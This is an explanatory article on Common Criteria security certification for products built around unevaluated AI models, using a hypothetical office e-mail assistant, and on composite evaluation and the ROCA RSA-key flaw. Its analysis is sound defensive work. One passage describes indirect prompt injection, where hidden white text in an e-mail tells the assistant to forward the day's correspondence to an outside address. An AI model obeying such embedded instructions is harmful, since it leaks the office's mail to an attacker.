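# Graded assurance levels for AI systems with unevaluated components

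## What certification examines, and what it leaves unexamined

Security certification checks an IT product before anyone relies on it. An independent laboratory examines the product against a written set of requirements, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Many certificates carry an assurance level, a grade for how much evidence the laboratory examined and how deeply it looked. Evaluators do little more than test the product against its manual at the lowest grade, but they also analyze formal, mathematical descriptions of its design at the highest. The main international standard is the Common Criteria (2022), which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 15408. Its grades, the Evaluation Assurance Levels, run from EAL1 to EAL7.

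These scales were developed for products whose makers could hand over a design and source code. A product built around a trained AI model is harder to place on them. Its maker has often bought the model from another company and has no design documents to show a laboratory. Even with full access to the model's weights, nobody could tell how it would behave by reading them. The value of a certificate for such a product therefore depends heavily on how the certifiers dealt with the model.

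### Who does what

The developer writes the security target, which specifies the parts of the product the laboratory will evaluate and what the developer claims about them. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, describes it as the basis for agreement between developer and evaluator on the exact scope of the work. User groups and governments write protection profiles for common types of product, such as firewalls, and developers can adopt these reusable sets of requirements.

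Evaluators at the laboratory install the product from the developer's own instructions, test it, search public sources for vulnerabilities that might apply and try to exploit them. They give their verdicts in a technical report, which is the most detailed record of the evaluation and goes to the certification body for review. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an American laboratory, notes in *SoK*, a survey of how evaluations go wrong, that the security target and a certification report become public but the technical report does not, so the buyer never sees it.

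Combitech's *Current certifications* lists, for example, version 1.0.1 of a gateway for exchanging information between networks. Saab is both its developer and its sponsor, and Combitech's laboratory evaluated it at EAL4 with one added requirement on fixing flaws.

Developers choose and pay their laboratories. Evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Patel expects commercial pressure to affect the work wherever its depth is left to the evaluator's discretion. The certification body is supposed to counter that pressure. It was traditionally part of a national scheme, but according to atsec's *one year of eucc*, national schemes in the European Union may have issued no new certificates since the start of March 2026, and an EU-wide scheme has replaced them. The firm atsec runs a certification body under the new scheme and plans to use it on projects with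 two of atsec's own laboratories.

Governments also accept each other's certificates, within limits. The recognition arrangement had 36 participants in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. They recognise levels only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows a protection profile developed by an international technical community, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page. The United Kingdom still recognises certificates but stopped issuing them in 2019 because it judged that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to overall security.

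### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers one version of a product, in one configuration, against one security target. It does not extend to the next version or to features outside the security target. Patel points out that a product can be certified even if no evaluator examined the features its customers use most.

Under the Common Criteria, the parts that evaluators examine make up the target of evaluation. Everything else, including any remaining parts of the same product, is the operational environment, which evaluators assume is correct and do not test. For instance, an operating system's security target might assume a firewall that lets through only one kind of traffic. The buyer is responsible for making sure their firewall does this.

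The standard therefore leaves the buyer to check whether the security target describes the buyer's own security problem, whether the buyer's environment meets the conditions assumed in the target, and whether staff followed the developer's guidance when they installed the product and still follow it. If any of these checks fails, the buyer cannot rely on the certificate. The certificate also becomes less useful over time. As Patel observes, when a developer releases a security patch, each customer must either install it and leave the certified version behind, or keep the certified version and its known flaw.

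### Functions and assurance

A product's security functions are the protections it offers, such as passwords, access rules and audit logs. Assurance is justified confidence that the product meets its stated security requirements. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) illustrates the difference with two painted picnic tables, one made of pressure-treated lumber and the other of untreated lumber. The tables look alike and seat the same number of people, but the treated one will probably last longer.

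A second example in the same report is closer to the difficulty with AI models. In it, staff with security clearances develop a product in a guarded building and document every step, while other people produce an identical product without clearances, guards or documents. Evaluators would give the second product a much lower assurance rating because they have less reason to believe it is secure, though it may be just as secure as the first.

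Assurance comes in grades because evaluators cannot examine everything and each further kind of evidence costs money. In principle, they could prove that the code the machine executes satisfies the security policy. The National Research Council judged this beyond the technology of 1991 and considered product interfaces too complex to test exhaustively. Rating schemes therefore relied on indirect evidence, such as design documents, controlled development and independent analysis, and required more of it at each higher grade.

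A high level therefore does not measure a product's security. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, infer greater security from a higher level only when comparing products with the same, necessary security features. Past experience gives some reason to doubt even that inference. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that when independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. Patel cites a certified card PIN terminal that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a communication line inside.

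Graded scales began with the Orange Book, which the US Department of Defense published in August 1983. Its classes ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Most steps up required both more functions and more assurance, and only the step from B3 to A1 added assurance alone. Lipner reports that by 1990 just two general-purpose operating systems had completed evaluation at B2 or above. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom separated functions from assurance in their joint criteria, ITSEC. Their 1990 draft graded functions from F1 to F10 and assurance from E0 to E6, and required access to the detailed design and source code from E3 upwards. Version 1.2 of the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991) divided assurance into effectiveness (whether the chosen functions suit the threats and are strong enough) and correctness (whether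 the developer built them properly). The Common Criteria merged the American, Canadian and European documents during the 1990s and kept functions and assurance separate. The American scheme has since dropped the EALs and evaluates every product of a type against one protection profile, while many other countries still use the levels. ISO published the fifth edition of the standard's first part, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026, though the Saab gateway's certificate still cites the 2022 text.

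### A trained model as a component

The core of a trained model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good enough. A large language model has billions of them. The training data shaped the weights but is not included in the product. The code that runs the model is ordinary software that an evaluator can read, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model will answer a particular message, because that depends on the weights.

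A developer who buys a model rarely gets all of this. Some suppliers release a model's weights for anyone to download, but usually not the training data. Others offer only a network interface, through which the product sends text to the supplier's servers and receives text back, so the developer never holds the weights. The supplier may also replace the model behind the interface, so that the product no longer runs the version the laboratory tested.

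Security evaluators have faced a similar problem with random number generators. A device's encryption keys are only as good as its source of random numbers, and that source is often in a licensed chip that, according to Patel, the device maker cannot document and the chip supplier will not. A trained model adds another problem because evaluators test against a protection profile by working through lists. If the security target names twelve encryption options, the evaluator tries each one. There is no such list for a learned function, and Patel considers it unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should state. Patel's first-hand experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and mostly concerns network equipment, so the argument is based on how the standard works rather than on failed AI evaluations.

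A government office might buy an assistant to help with its incoming e-mail. The assistant consists of an access-control module and a logging module, both written by its developer, and a language model that the developer bought from another firm. The model reads each message, summarises it, drafts a reply and, where needed, requests an action such as opening a case file or forwarding the message to a colleague. The access-control module checks whether the assistant has permission for the action, and the logging module records it.

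The main threat is the content of the e-mail itself. A language model receives the office's instructions and the sender's message as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material to work on. A sender can therefore hide instructions in a message, perhaps in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the day's correspondence to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the model complies, it will request to read and send messages, which the office permits every day. The access-control module will approve the request, as its rules require, and the logging module will record it. Evaluators could examine both modules thoroughly and find no fault in either without learning whether the attack works.

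### What "unevaluated" can mean

People who call the model in this assistant unevaluated might have quite different situations in mind.

The developer may have drawn the boundary of the evaluation to exclude the model. The Common Criteria prescribe this for third-party components that evaluators lack the evidence to assess. The component becomes part of the operational environment, and the security target must include an objective that it "works as intended". For the e-mail assistant, that means assuming that the model ignores hidden instructions, so the evaluation leaves out the threat they pose. The resulting certificate could still be accurate about access control and logging. Evaluators have some power to object, because they check the security target first and can find an assumption unrealistic. The practice is old. The National Research Council found that in 1991 none of the computers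 with an American government rating included network software in the evaluated product, although many of them were going to be connected to networks. Patel thinks that each such exclusion may be reasonable, but that many of them together leave the evaluation with little substance.

Alternatively, the model lies inside the boundary but the laboratory can test only its behaviour. Persson advises developers to draw a boundary that includes the security functions and for which source code is available, but here those two requirements conflict. The standard forbids assumptions about the behaviour of anything inside the boundary, so the evaluators need evidence. They can send the assistant messages with hidden instructions and see whether it obeys. Obeying even one shows that it is vulnerable, but if it resists a thousand, a differently worded instruction might still work. A developer who promises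 more, such as design evidence for a part that somebody else made, risks the stall that Patel describes, in which the evaluators wait for documents that nobody can produce.

Somebody may also have evaluated the model for another purpose. Its supplier, for example, might have tested whether it gives dangerous answers to chat users. Reusing earlier work is legitimate in principle, and the Common Criteria give it as one reason for leaving a protection out of an evaluation. But the earlier testers examined a particular version and configuration, and assumed a particular kind of attacker. Results from chat tests have limited bearing on an assistant that reads strangers' e-mail and can forward files, unless the testers also tried hidden instructions and gave the model similar powers.

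In each of these situations the model is an unevaluated component of the assistant, a part whose design, construction and internals no evaluator has examined for this product, whether or not anyone has tested its behaviour. A certification body that receives the assistant must first decide what assurance level a developer can claim for a product built around such a part. The answer depends partly on how much a laboratory can find out about a model without looking inside it. Because most developers will go on buying models instead of training them, certifiers also need a policy for off-the-shelf components, parts made for general sale or release that the product's developer usually cannot document. Certifiers could exclude such parts, test them from outside, accept another body's evaluation, or limit what the parts can do.

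## How high a product with an unexamined model can rise on the Common Criteria scale

The level the e-mail assistant can claim depends on the evidence its developer can give a laboratory. The Common Criteria (2022) define seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, each a fixed package of such evidence. Each level keeps the demands of the one below, often in a stricter form, and adds others. ISO published a new edition of the packages in April 2026, which revised the terminology and corrected mistakes but did not change the levels.

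| Level | Main additions to the evidence | Attackers the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of the interfaces; user guidance | Basic; evaluators only search public sources and test what they find |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Basic design; security architecture; the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Fuller design; wider testing; security of the development site | Basic |
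| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Design of individual modules; source code or its equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design; well-structured internals | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies; minimally complex internals | High |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Formal high-level design, with proof that it matches the interfaces | High |

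The last column gives the attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. A semi-formal description uses a notation with fixed rules, such as a state diagram, and a formal one is mathematical.

EAL1 is meant for products that face no serious threats, and a laboratory should be able to complete the evaluation at little cost and without the developer's help. EAL2 requires the developer's cooperation but allows for an incomplete development record, as with many older systems. EAL4 is the highest level developers can probably afford for a product they have already built.

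Under the Common Criteria, developers may add requirements to a level, as Saab did for its gateway, but they may not remove any. A developer who has source code for everything except the model therefore cannot claim EAL4 and list the model as an exception. Separate packages exist for products assembled from parts that laboratories have already evaluated, but no laboratory has evaluated the assistant's model.

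The 2022 edition offers one way to soften this rule. In a multi-assurance evaluation, evaluators apply different sets of requirements to different parts of a product, and can apply a further set to the whole. The assistant's access-control module could then meet the requirements of EAL4 while the model met only those of EAL1. This works only if the developer follows a combination of protection profiles that already assigns requirements to each part, so someone would first have to write a profile for the model.

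### With the model inside the boundary

Suppose the developer claims that the assistant sends correspondence only where the office's staff want it to go, whatever an incoming message contains. The access-control module cannot guarantee this alone, because the office permits forwarding, so the claim also depends on the model. The standard defines a product's security functionality as everything the product relies on to enforce its claims, which in this case includes the model.

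A laboratory can evaluate the assistant at EAL1 if it has a description of the interfaces, the user guidance and a copy to test. It must also identify the version uniquely, so the developer would need a fixed version of the model, not one the supplier can replace behind a network interface. The evaluators start by searching public sources for known weaknesses, and they would find indirect prompt injection almost at once. If a simple hidden instruction then worked in their tests, the assistant would fail even at EAL1, the lowest level.

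At EAL2 the developer must divide the design into subsystems and summarise what each one does to enforce the claims. Common Criteria (2012), an older text of the standard, defines this summary as an overview of the subsystem's actions. ISO issued a new edition of that part of the standard in May 2026, so the current wording may differ. The developer could treat the model as one subsystem that reads a message and returns a summary, a draft reply and any requests for action.

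The security architecture is harder, because the developer has to explain why attackers cannot tamper with the security functions or bypass them. For the model, this includes explaining why text in an e-mail cannot change what the model does. The developer has no basis for that explanation when the model processes instructions and messages as one run of text. A lenient certification body might accept a description of the filters around the model, together with the developer's test results, but a strict one would limit the assistant to EAL1.

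EAL3 requires evidence that only the supplier holds. The developer must describe the enforcing behaviour of each subsystem in full and document the security of the development site, which should give some confidence that nobody tampered with the product during development. For the model, this evidence must cover the supplier's training process, including who could alter the training data. A developer who downloaded the weights knows little or nothing about that process. The product therefore cannot reach EAL3 unless the supplier cooperates or the certification body agrees to treat the model as a finished part that the developer checks on arrival.

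The assistant would fail to reach EAL4 even if the supplier cooperated. That level requires the developer to describe each enforcing module in enough detail that another programmer could write it without making further design decisions. The supplier cannot describe a language model this way, because the model's behaviour came from training rather than a designer's specification.

On this reading of the requirements, a product with an unexamined model can realistically reach EAL2 at most, and EAL1 is the safer claim. A developer who stopped at EAL2 would lose little abroad, since mutual recognition generally ends at that level.

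Attack testing is the most relevant evidence about prompt injection, but the more demanding kinds belong to levels above the ceiling. At EAL4, evaluators analyse vulnerabilities using the design and source code. The standard requires those documents for the deeper analysis, though a developer can depart from that requirement by giving a written reason. An EAL2 evaluation with the vulnerability analysis of EAL4 or EAL5 might be more useful to the office than plain EAL2, but the certification body would have to accept skilled attack from outside as a substitute for reading the design.

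### Whether open weights count as source code

If the supplier has published the model's weights, the developer might offer them as the source code that EAL4 requires. The standard's term is "implementation representation", the least abstract form of the product, from which the developer can generate the product without further design decisions. Weights fit that definition if they come with the code that runs the model. Secret weights are not necessarily an obstacle, because the Common Criteria allow a developer to show evaluators source code on its own premises without giving them a copy, and the supplier of a closed model could make the same offer.

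Other parts of the requirement fit less well. The developer must supply the code in the form its own programmers use. A company that adapts a published model does work with weights, but the supplier's engineers worked largely with training data and training code. For them, the weights are closer to a compiled program.

The nearest precedent is the treatment of obfuscated code, which is source code that a developer has made unreadable with a tool before compiling it. According to the standard, evaluators may need far more time to analyse obfuscated code, and it requires details of the tool so that they can have the readable version. A model's weights are at least as hard to read as obfuscated code, and they have no readable original.

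The developer must also show which parts of the code correspond to which parts of the design. At EAL4 this mapping covers a sample of the code, and from EAL6 it covers all of it. Evaluators use the mapping to check that the product contains the functions described in the design. For an access-control module, the sample might be the fifty lines that compare a request with a table of permissions, but nobody can pick out the weights that make a model ignore instructions in an e-mail. Researchers have linked some patterns inside language models to specific behaviours, but these links are far less complete than a mapping that an evaluator could check against a design.

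EAL5 requires well-structured internals because people find well-structured software easier to understand and test. A language model repeats the same few kinds of layer dozens of times, but this does not make its learned weights any easier to understand. A supplier could still argue that the repetition makes the model well structured, because the standard leaves the meaning of that term to the customs of each technology. EAL6 also requires minimal complexity, which a supplier could hardly claim for a component with billions of weights.

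Open weights may therefore satisfy the wording of the source-code requirement, but the assistant would still fail EAL4 on the mapping and the module descriptions. Open weights are useful in practice because the laboratory can be sure which version it is testing and can run as many tests as it likes.

### What formal verification can prove

At EAL6 the developer chooses security policies, describes them mathematically, and proves that the product cannot reach an insecure state. For the assistant, the natural choice is access control, and an insecure state would be one in which the module has granted a request without a matching permission. The e-mail attack would still work after such a proof, because the office permits every request it involves.

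Researchers can also prove some properties of neural networks themselves. In 2017 a group at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program for this purpose, and tried it on an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system consisted of 45 small networks, each with 300 internal units, about 13,000 weights, and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. For most of the networks, the group proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never outputs a no-conflict advisory. The proof covers every combination of inputs within the stated ranges, which testing could not do.

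Entrants in a yearly competition for such programs have since attempted much larger networks, including VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But the properties they check are narrower. A typical one is that slight changes to the pixels of one photograph do not change its label, and the researchers have to start again for each new photograph.

Large language models are hard to verify because they have billions of weights and because each of these proofs requires a property written as a formula over inputs and outputs. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be written as ranges of angles and speeds, but no comparable formula distinguishes an e-mail that contains a malicious instruction from one in which a colleague asks the office to forward the minutes. Faster verification programs will not help until somebody can state that property.

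EAL7 also requires a formal specification of the product's subsystems and a proof that this specification agrees with the specification of the interfaces. According to the Common Criteria, developers can in practice use EAL7 only for products with a narrow security function.

### With the model outside the boundary

Most of these obstacles disappear if the developer moves the model into the operational environment. Two modules of ordinary software remain, and EAL4 becomes a reasonable aim because the developer has design documents and source code for both. The certificate would then cover access control and logging at EAL4, on the assumption that the model works as intended.

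An EAL1 certificate that included the model would give the office more information about the attack it has most reason to fear than this certificate would. The Common Criteria state that nobody should misrepresent the evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole. A developer who advertised an "EAL4-certified e-mail assistant" would be making that misrepresentation.

The developer could achieve much the same result without moving the boundary, by claiming only access control and logging. The standard distinguishes parts of a product that enforce its claims from parts that support them or do not interfere with them. Under the narrower claim, the developer could present the model as a source of requests that enforces nothing. The model would still be inside the target of evaluation, but evaluators would check that it could not interfere with the other modules and otherwise examine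 it much less closely.

The developer could make better use of the boundary by applying access control to the model. Anything outside the boundary that interacts with the product counts as an external entity, as human users do, and access control is meant to restrain users. For example, the developer could add a rule that no correspondence goes to an address outside the office until an official has approved it. Evaluators can test that rule and read the code that enforces it, and it holds whatever the model requests. However, staff must then approve every reply to the public, and the rule doesn't stop a hidden instruction from making the model summarise a message falsely.

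The American scheme might not accept an evaluation that excludes the model. atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 core functionality* explains that a scheme policy, updated in February 2025, requires protection profiles to cover a product's core functionality, meaning the main purpose for which its maker markets it. An office buys the assistant to read and answer e-mail, and the model does that work. A profile limited to access control and logging would therefore seem to leave out the core functionality.

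### Drawing the boundary and testing what lies inside

Patel lists nine recurring failures in the order of an evaluation, starting with badly drawn boundaries. According to the revision history of one published security target, the developer enlarged the boundary to answer the certifier's objections. The history of another, for Red Hat's JBoss application platform, shows that the boundary moved in both directions, as one revision removed requirements and a later one added components.

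Patel attributes such trouble to how companies choose the scope. Marketing staff want to certify as much as possible, consultants look for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate, and both settle the scope before anyone asks who can produce the evidence. Patel recommends that companies name, before signing the contract, whoever will supply design evidence and test access for each component inside the boundary. The developer could arrange test access to the assistant's model but would have nobody to name for the design evidence.

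Patel also describes how developers delegate security functions to the environment. For example, a security target can leave login checks to the buyer's own user directory, so that a function evaluators might have tested becomes an assumption. The objective that the model works as intended is a much larger delegation of the same kind. A competent administrator can check how a directory is set up, but the office has no comparable way to check that a model will ignore hidden instructions.

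Keeping the model inside the boundary brings up Patel's other argument, that evaluators cannot list a learned function's behaviours and test them one by one. Some related difficulties make the problem worse:

- Evaluators test each option separately, and even for ordinary products the prescribed tests do not cover combinations. A language model's response depends on the whole text in front of it, so combinations are most of what there is to test.
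- People tend to discover the typical failures of learned components, such as mistakes caused by slightly altered inputs, and cannot specify them in advance.
- A product has to refuse a bad input for the right reason. In Patel's example, a device that rejects a broken chain of certificates with an unrelated error has not passed. If a model ignores a hidden instruction, the evaluators usually cannot tell why.

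Patel leaves the problem open, and the study is qualitative, with no figures for how often each failure occurs.

On 1 October 2026, speakers at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome proposed a modular protection profile for products based on any kind of machine learning. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) summarises the proposal. The speakers said current practice concentrates on exploiting the model. They would instead have evaluators apply vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing to the assets specific to an AI system, as the draft European standard prEN 18282 defines them.

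This partly answers Patel, because evaluators can list a system's assets even if they cannot list a model's behaviours. For the e-mail assistant, they might test whether an intruder could replace the model's weights file, alter the office's standing instructions or read stored correspondence. Laboratories have established methods for testing these threats. The approach would also work for a model bought from a supplier, since a developer can protect a file without understanding its contents.

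However, someone can send the model a malicious e-mail without breaking into anything, because the office's mail system delivers it. Evaluators who do not try to exploit the model will not find out whether it obeys such a message. The speakers believe that their method can support a solid evaluation of an AI system, but for the assistant it would do so only for the parts around the model. The method does fit the expectation in ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), another talk at the conference, that certifiers will adapt their existing roles and activities to AI rather than replace them.

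### Graded levels or a common profile

The American scheme dropped the levels, as NIST's glossary entry *Evaluation Assurance Level* also records, and moved to exact conformance. Under exact conformance, every requirement in a security target must come from the protection profile.

Cost was part of the reason. Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* describes an "arms race" over levels, in which evaluations became slower and more expensive as laboratories had to review more and more evidence. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* makes the more serious accusation that vendors drew a narrow boundary to speed up the evaluation, then advertised a high level without mentioning the boundary. The EAL4 assistant with its model left outside would be a clear example. Black Box's *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing* adds that vendors chose which security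 requirements to claim, which made similar products hard to compare. All three companies have products or services to sell, but the complaint about narrow boundaries matches what Patel reports.

Exact conformance lets buyers compare products of the same type, but Patel points out that they lose the graded depth of the EALs. The vulnerability analysis in these evaluations assumes an attacker with basic attack potential, but the products that seek certification tend to attract stronger attackers. A developer who wants a deeper examination cannot add it to the certificate, because exact conformance rules out additions. Patel advises such developers to pay for further attack testing separately.

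Exact conformance has a further disadvantage for a product built around a trained model. It depends on a profile with instructions for testing each requirement, and Patel points out that nobody yet knows how to write those instructions for a learned function. A profile like the one presented in Rome could include them for the surrounding assets, but its certificate would have no grade to show buyers that evaluators had not tried to exploit the model. An EAL1 certificate would at least show that the examination was shallow.

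However, the American rule on core functionality addresses the abuse that discredited the high levels, and the EALs have no equivalent rule. Certifiers could combine the two by requiring the model to stay inside the evaluation boundary and then awarding whatever level the evidence supports. The e-mail assistant would then receive EAL1 or perhaps EAL2, and it would have to compete with products advertised as EAL4 for their access control alone.

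## Building on parts certified earlier: composition rules and the ROCA flaw

If the supplier of the e-mail assistant's model had it evaluated first, the assistant's developer could try to reuse the results instead of producing evidence about a part it didn't make. Certifiers call this composition. Smart-card makers have relied on it for years, because one company usually makes the chip and others write the software that runs on it, and none of them wants to pay to have the chip evaluated again for every new card.

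The Common Criteria (2022) describe several ways parts can fit together. In a layered product, one part runs on top of another and uses its functions, as card software does with a chip. In a networked product, the parts communicate over a channel. In an embedded product, a part such as a software library sits inside a larger one with little to separate them. The standard offers two methods, composed packages and composite evaluation, and both are only for layered products.

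### Composed packages

The Common Criteria define three composed packages, CAP-A, CAP-B and CAP-C, for combining two layers that laboratories have already evaluated, or are evaluating, each against its own security target. Evaluators reuse the earlier results and concentrate on the interface. They check what the upper layer needs from the lower one, test whether the lower layer provides it, and look for vulnerabilities that arise from joining the two. CAP-A requires a description of the interfaces and does not involve the lower layer's developer. CAP-B adds the design of subsystems, and CAP-C adds the design of individual modules.

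Even CAP-C covers only attackers with Enhanced-Basic attack potential, the same as EAL4. An attack's score depends partly on how much the attacker must know about the product, and the evaluators of the combination get too little design information to work out what a well-informed attacker could do. This limits the combination's level even if each layer's own level is much higher.

Schwarz, Müller and colleagues (2015), in *Trustworthy MILS*, considered whether the packages would suit aircraft electronics. A CAP-C evaluation requires an EAL4 evaluation of every part, an EAL1 evaluation of the whole, and a separate assessment of each pair in which one part relies on another, so the work can grow very quickly with the number of parts. The method also assumes that certified parts are basically secure and that new vulnerabilities arise only at the interfaces between them. It therefore allows very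 little uncertified code between the parts. That would be a problem for the e-mail assistant, since much of it is code that connects the model to mail and files.

### Composite evaluation of smart cards

Bank cards and signature cards must resist attackers with high attack potential, and a composed package cannot show that they do. Card makers also wanted an ordinary EAL so buyers could compare their cards with products that a laboratory had evaluated as a whole.

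In a composite evaluation, a laboratory evaluates the chip first. The same laboratory or another one then evaluates the whole card, including the software, and reuses the chip results. The card can claim any level, but the method assumes that the chip's level is at least as high. The card's software may rely only on chip functions that the chip's evaluators examined.

The chip's full technical report contains the chip maker's secrets, so the card's evaluators may not be allowed to read it. The chip's evaluators write a shorter report for them, and the chip's certification body checks it against the full one. According to the Common Criteria, it contains:

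- the chip's exact identity and version, its assurance level and the verdict;
- an outline of the design, which shows how well separated the main components are;
- the configuration that the laboratory evaluated, with any settings that affect resistance to attack and a way to check them;
- the development and production sites, with the date of the latest audit;
- the attacks that the evaluators considered, their tests, results and scores, with enough detail to reproduce any attack that the card's software must help to stop;
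- observations and recommendations for the next evaluators.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) is guidance shared by European certification bodies. Under it, the chip's evaluation report goes to the card's evaluators and their certification body but not to the software's developer. The developer works from the chip's security target, certification report and user guidance, so the chip's evaluators must make sure the user guidance includes every precaution the evaluation report recommends.

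The card's evaluators attack the finished card but do not have to repeat the chip's functional tests. Common Criteria's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2012), an earlier version of the rules, treats the chip's certificate as sufficient proof of those tests, and the report does not describe them.

The report loses value as attacks improve, so it is valid for at most 18 months, and the card's evaluators must submit their full attack results within that time. If a card has several layers, such as an application on an operating system on a chip, the deadline is based on the oldest report in the chain. The certification body can demand a reassessment sooner if attack methods change greatly. Evaluators then renew the attack analysis of the chip, or the chip's certification body confirms that the old results still hold.

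The EU scheme has also adopted composite evaluation. Its rules define a composite product as one that depends on the security functions of an underlying product certified under the same scheme (EUR-Lex, 2025). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, maintains the detailed requirements in *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC:2022* (2025).

### The non-interference proposal

Both methods can require a lot of new work when a developer replaces one part. In *Non-Interfering Composed Evaluation*, Furgel, Saftig and colleagues propose doing more of the work earlier, while evaluating each part. They aim to show that the parts do not interfere, meaning no part can undermine another's certified security policy. The parts may still communicate in the ways their security targets allow.

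The evaluators of each part have its full design, so they are best placed to list everything it needs from its surroundings to stay secure. The evaluators of the whole then compare each list with the functions and guidance of the other parts. If every need is met, they can skip the vulnerability analysis of the whole, and the whole could in principle reach EAL7. If a list matches the other parts only partly, they run extra integration tests. If two parts have contradictory requirements, for example on timing, the whole cannot be certified.

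The evaluation effort depends on the architecture. When N parts share one environment and interact directly, evaluators have to compare every pair, which takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten parts. If a separation kernel, a small operating system that keeps programs apart, blocks direct communication between the parts, evaluators need only N demonstrations.

The method depends on complete lists. If the evaluators of one part overlook a hidden channel, their mistake carries over into every product that uses the part, and nobody analyses the whole product, which might have revealed it. A language model would also have trouble qualifying, because the method requires evaluators to analyse all of a part's possible internal states, which is infeasible for a model with billions of weights.

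### Whether the weakest part sets the level

Furgel and colleagues add the rule that the whole can rank no higher than its lowest-ranked part. ECSO's *European Cyber Security Certification* (2020), a guide from a European association of companies, researchers and public authorities, adopts much the same rule and explains that reusing an evaluation result does not make the evaluation deeper. A product assembled from medium-level parts therefore stays at medium unless somebody tests the parts again. The rule sets only an upper limit because, as Schwarz and colleagues point out, secure parts do not necessarily make a secure whole.

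The rule is harder to defend when the weak part performs no security function. Suppose a smart card carries a certified payment application and an uncertified program that counts loyalty points. Taken literally, the rule would leave the payment application with no level. The Common Criteria, however, allow parts of a composite product to lie outside the target of evaluation if evaluators establish that those parts cannot interfere with the software inside it, either directly or through the chip's functions. The payment application then keeps its level, but the mechanism that separates the two programs must also meet that level.

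The lowest-part rule therefore applies only to the parts that a claim depends on, including the one that keeps the others separate. The definition of non-interference that Furgel and colleagues use supports this reading, because a part that cannot undermine another part's policy cannot weaken the claims based on that policy, whatever its assurance level.

ECSO also describes products containing a part with a higher assurance level than the whole. A mobile phone's SIM card, for example, is likely to have a higher level than the phone because it protects assets essential to the network operator. A single grade for the product cannot show this difference, and ECSO asks what a "basic" certificate means to a buyer when the component that protects the keys has a "high" one.

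The e-mail assistant's assurance level depends on what its developer claims. The rule that an official must approve outgoing messages could reach EAL4, provided the model cannot change the rule or approve its own requests. If the developer claims that hidden instructions do not affect the assistant's summaries, the assistant can rank no higher than the model.

### Parts that suppliers will not document

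Composition requires a supplier who is willing to cooperate. Cryptography illustrates what happens without one. Patel observes that it is usually the part of a product that the developer did the least to build. The algorithms come from a library and the random numbers from a chip.

American protection profiles require an account of where a device's random numbers physically come from, tests that detect a failing source, and an estimate of randomness based on the source's raw output. The account can't be written for a licensed chip that comes without documentation. The device's software may also have no supported way to release the raw output. The analysis needs more of this data than a small device can store, so evaluators have used scripts to move it off the device in pieces.

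Libraries more often come with a certificate that does not fully match the product. The American scheme requires a validation certificate for every claimed algorithm that NIST has a programme to test. The library's certificate might omit the key size that the product uses, apply to a different processor, or predate the latest patch. The laboratory cannot substitute its own tests, so the evaluation stops until somebody obtains the right certificate. ECSO expects evaluators to reuse much of a library's evaluation if the product has the same hardware and operating system, but to recheck most of the evidence if these are very different.

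In these cases the developer can wait for the supplier, switch to a documented part or give up the claim. An undisclosed part can do more damage than an undocumented one, because evaluators search for known vulnerabilities by product name. Patel points out that they cannot look up an outdated library nobody has told them about.

### The ROCA flaw

Certified and documented parts can fail too. In October 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed ROCA ("Return of Coppersmith's Attack"), a flaw in a software library that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under Common Criteria at EAL5 with added requirements.

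An RSA public key contains a number N, which is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who works out the primes can sign documents or decrypt messages as the key's owner. A small chip needs a long time to find large primes, because most random candidates turn out to be divisible by some small prime. Infineon's library avoided this by constructing candidates of the form

p = k · M + (65537^a mod M)

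Here M is the product of the smallest primes (the first 126 for a 2048-bit key), and k and a are random. No prime factor of M can divide a candidate of this form, which saves the chip much of the work of finding a prime. However, the formula leaves far fewer possible primes. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but has only about 99 bits of randomness.

The formula also leaves a trace in the public key. When divided by M, both p and q leave a remainder that is a power of 65537, so their product N does too. This almost never happens by chance, and anyone can check a public key for it in a fraction of a second.

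To break a vulnerable key, an attacker guesses the exponent a and then computes the rest of the prime with a method Don Coppersmith published in 1996. There are far too many exponents to try them all, so the researchers replaced M with a smaller number that divides it, for which 65537 has many fewer distinct powers. They estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would take at most 97 days on a single processor core. A 2048-bit key would take up to about 141 years, but an attacker could divide the work among thousands of rented processors for roughly $20,000 to $40,000.

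The flaw spread because many companies built on the same chips. Some wrote card operating systems and applications for them, and others put them into identity cards, login tokens and laptops, where the chips protect disk-encryption keys. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the real number might be hundreds of times higher.

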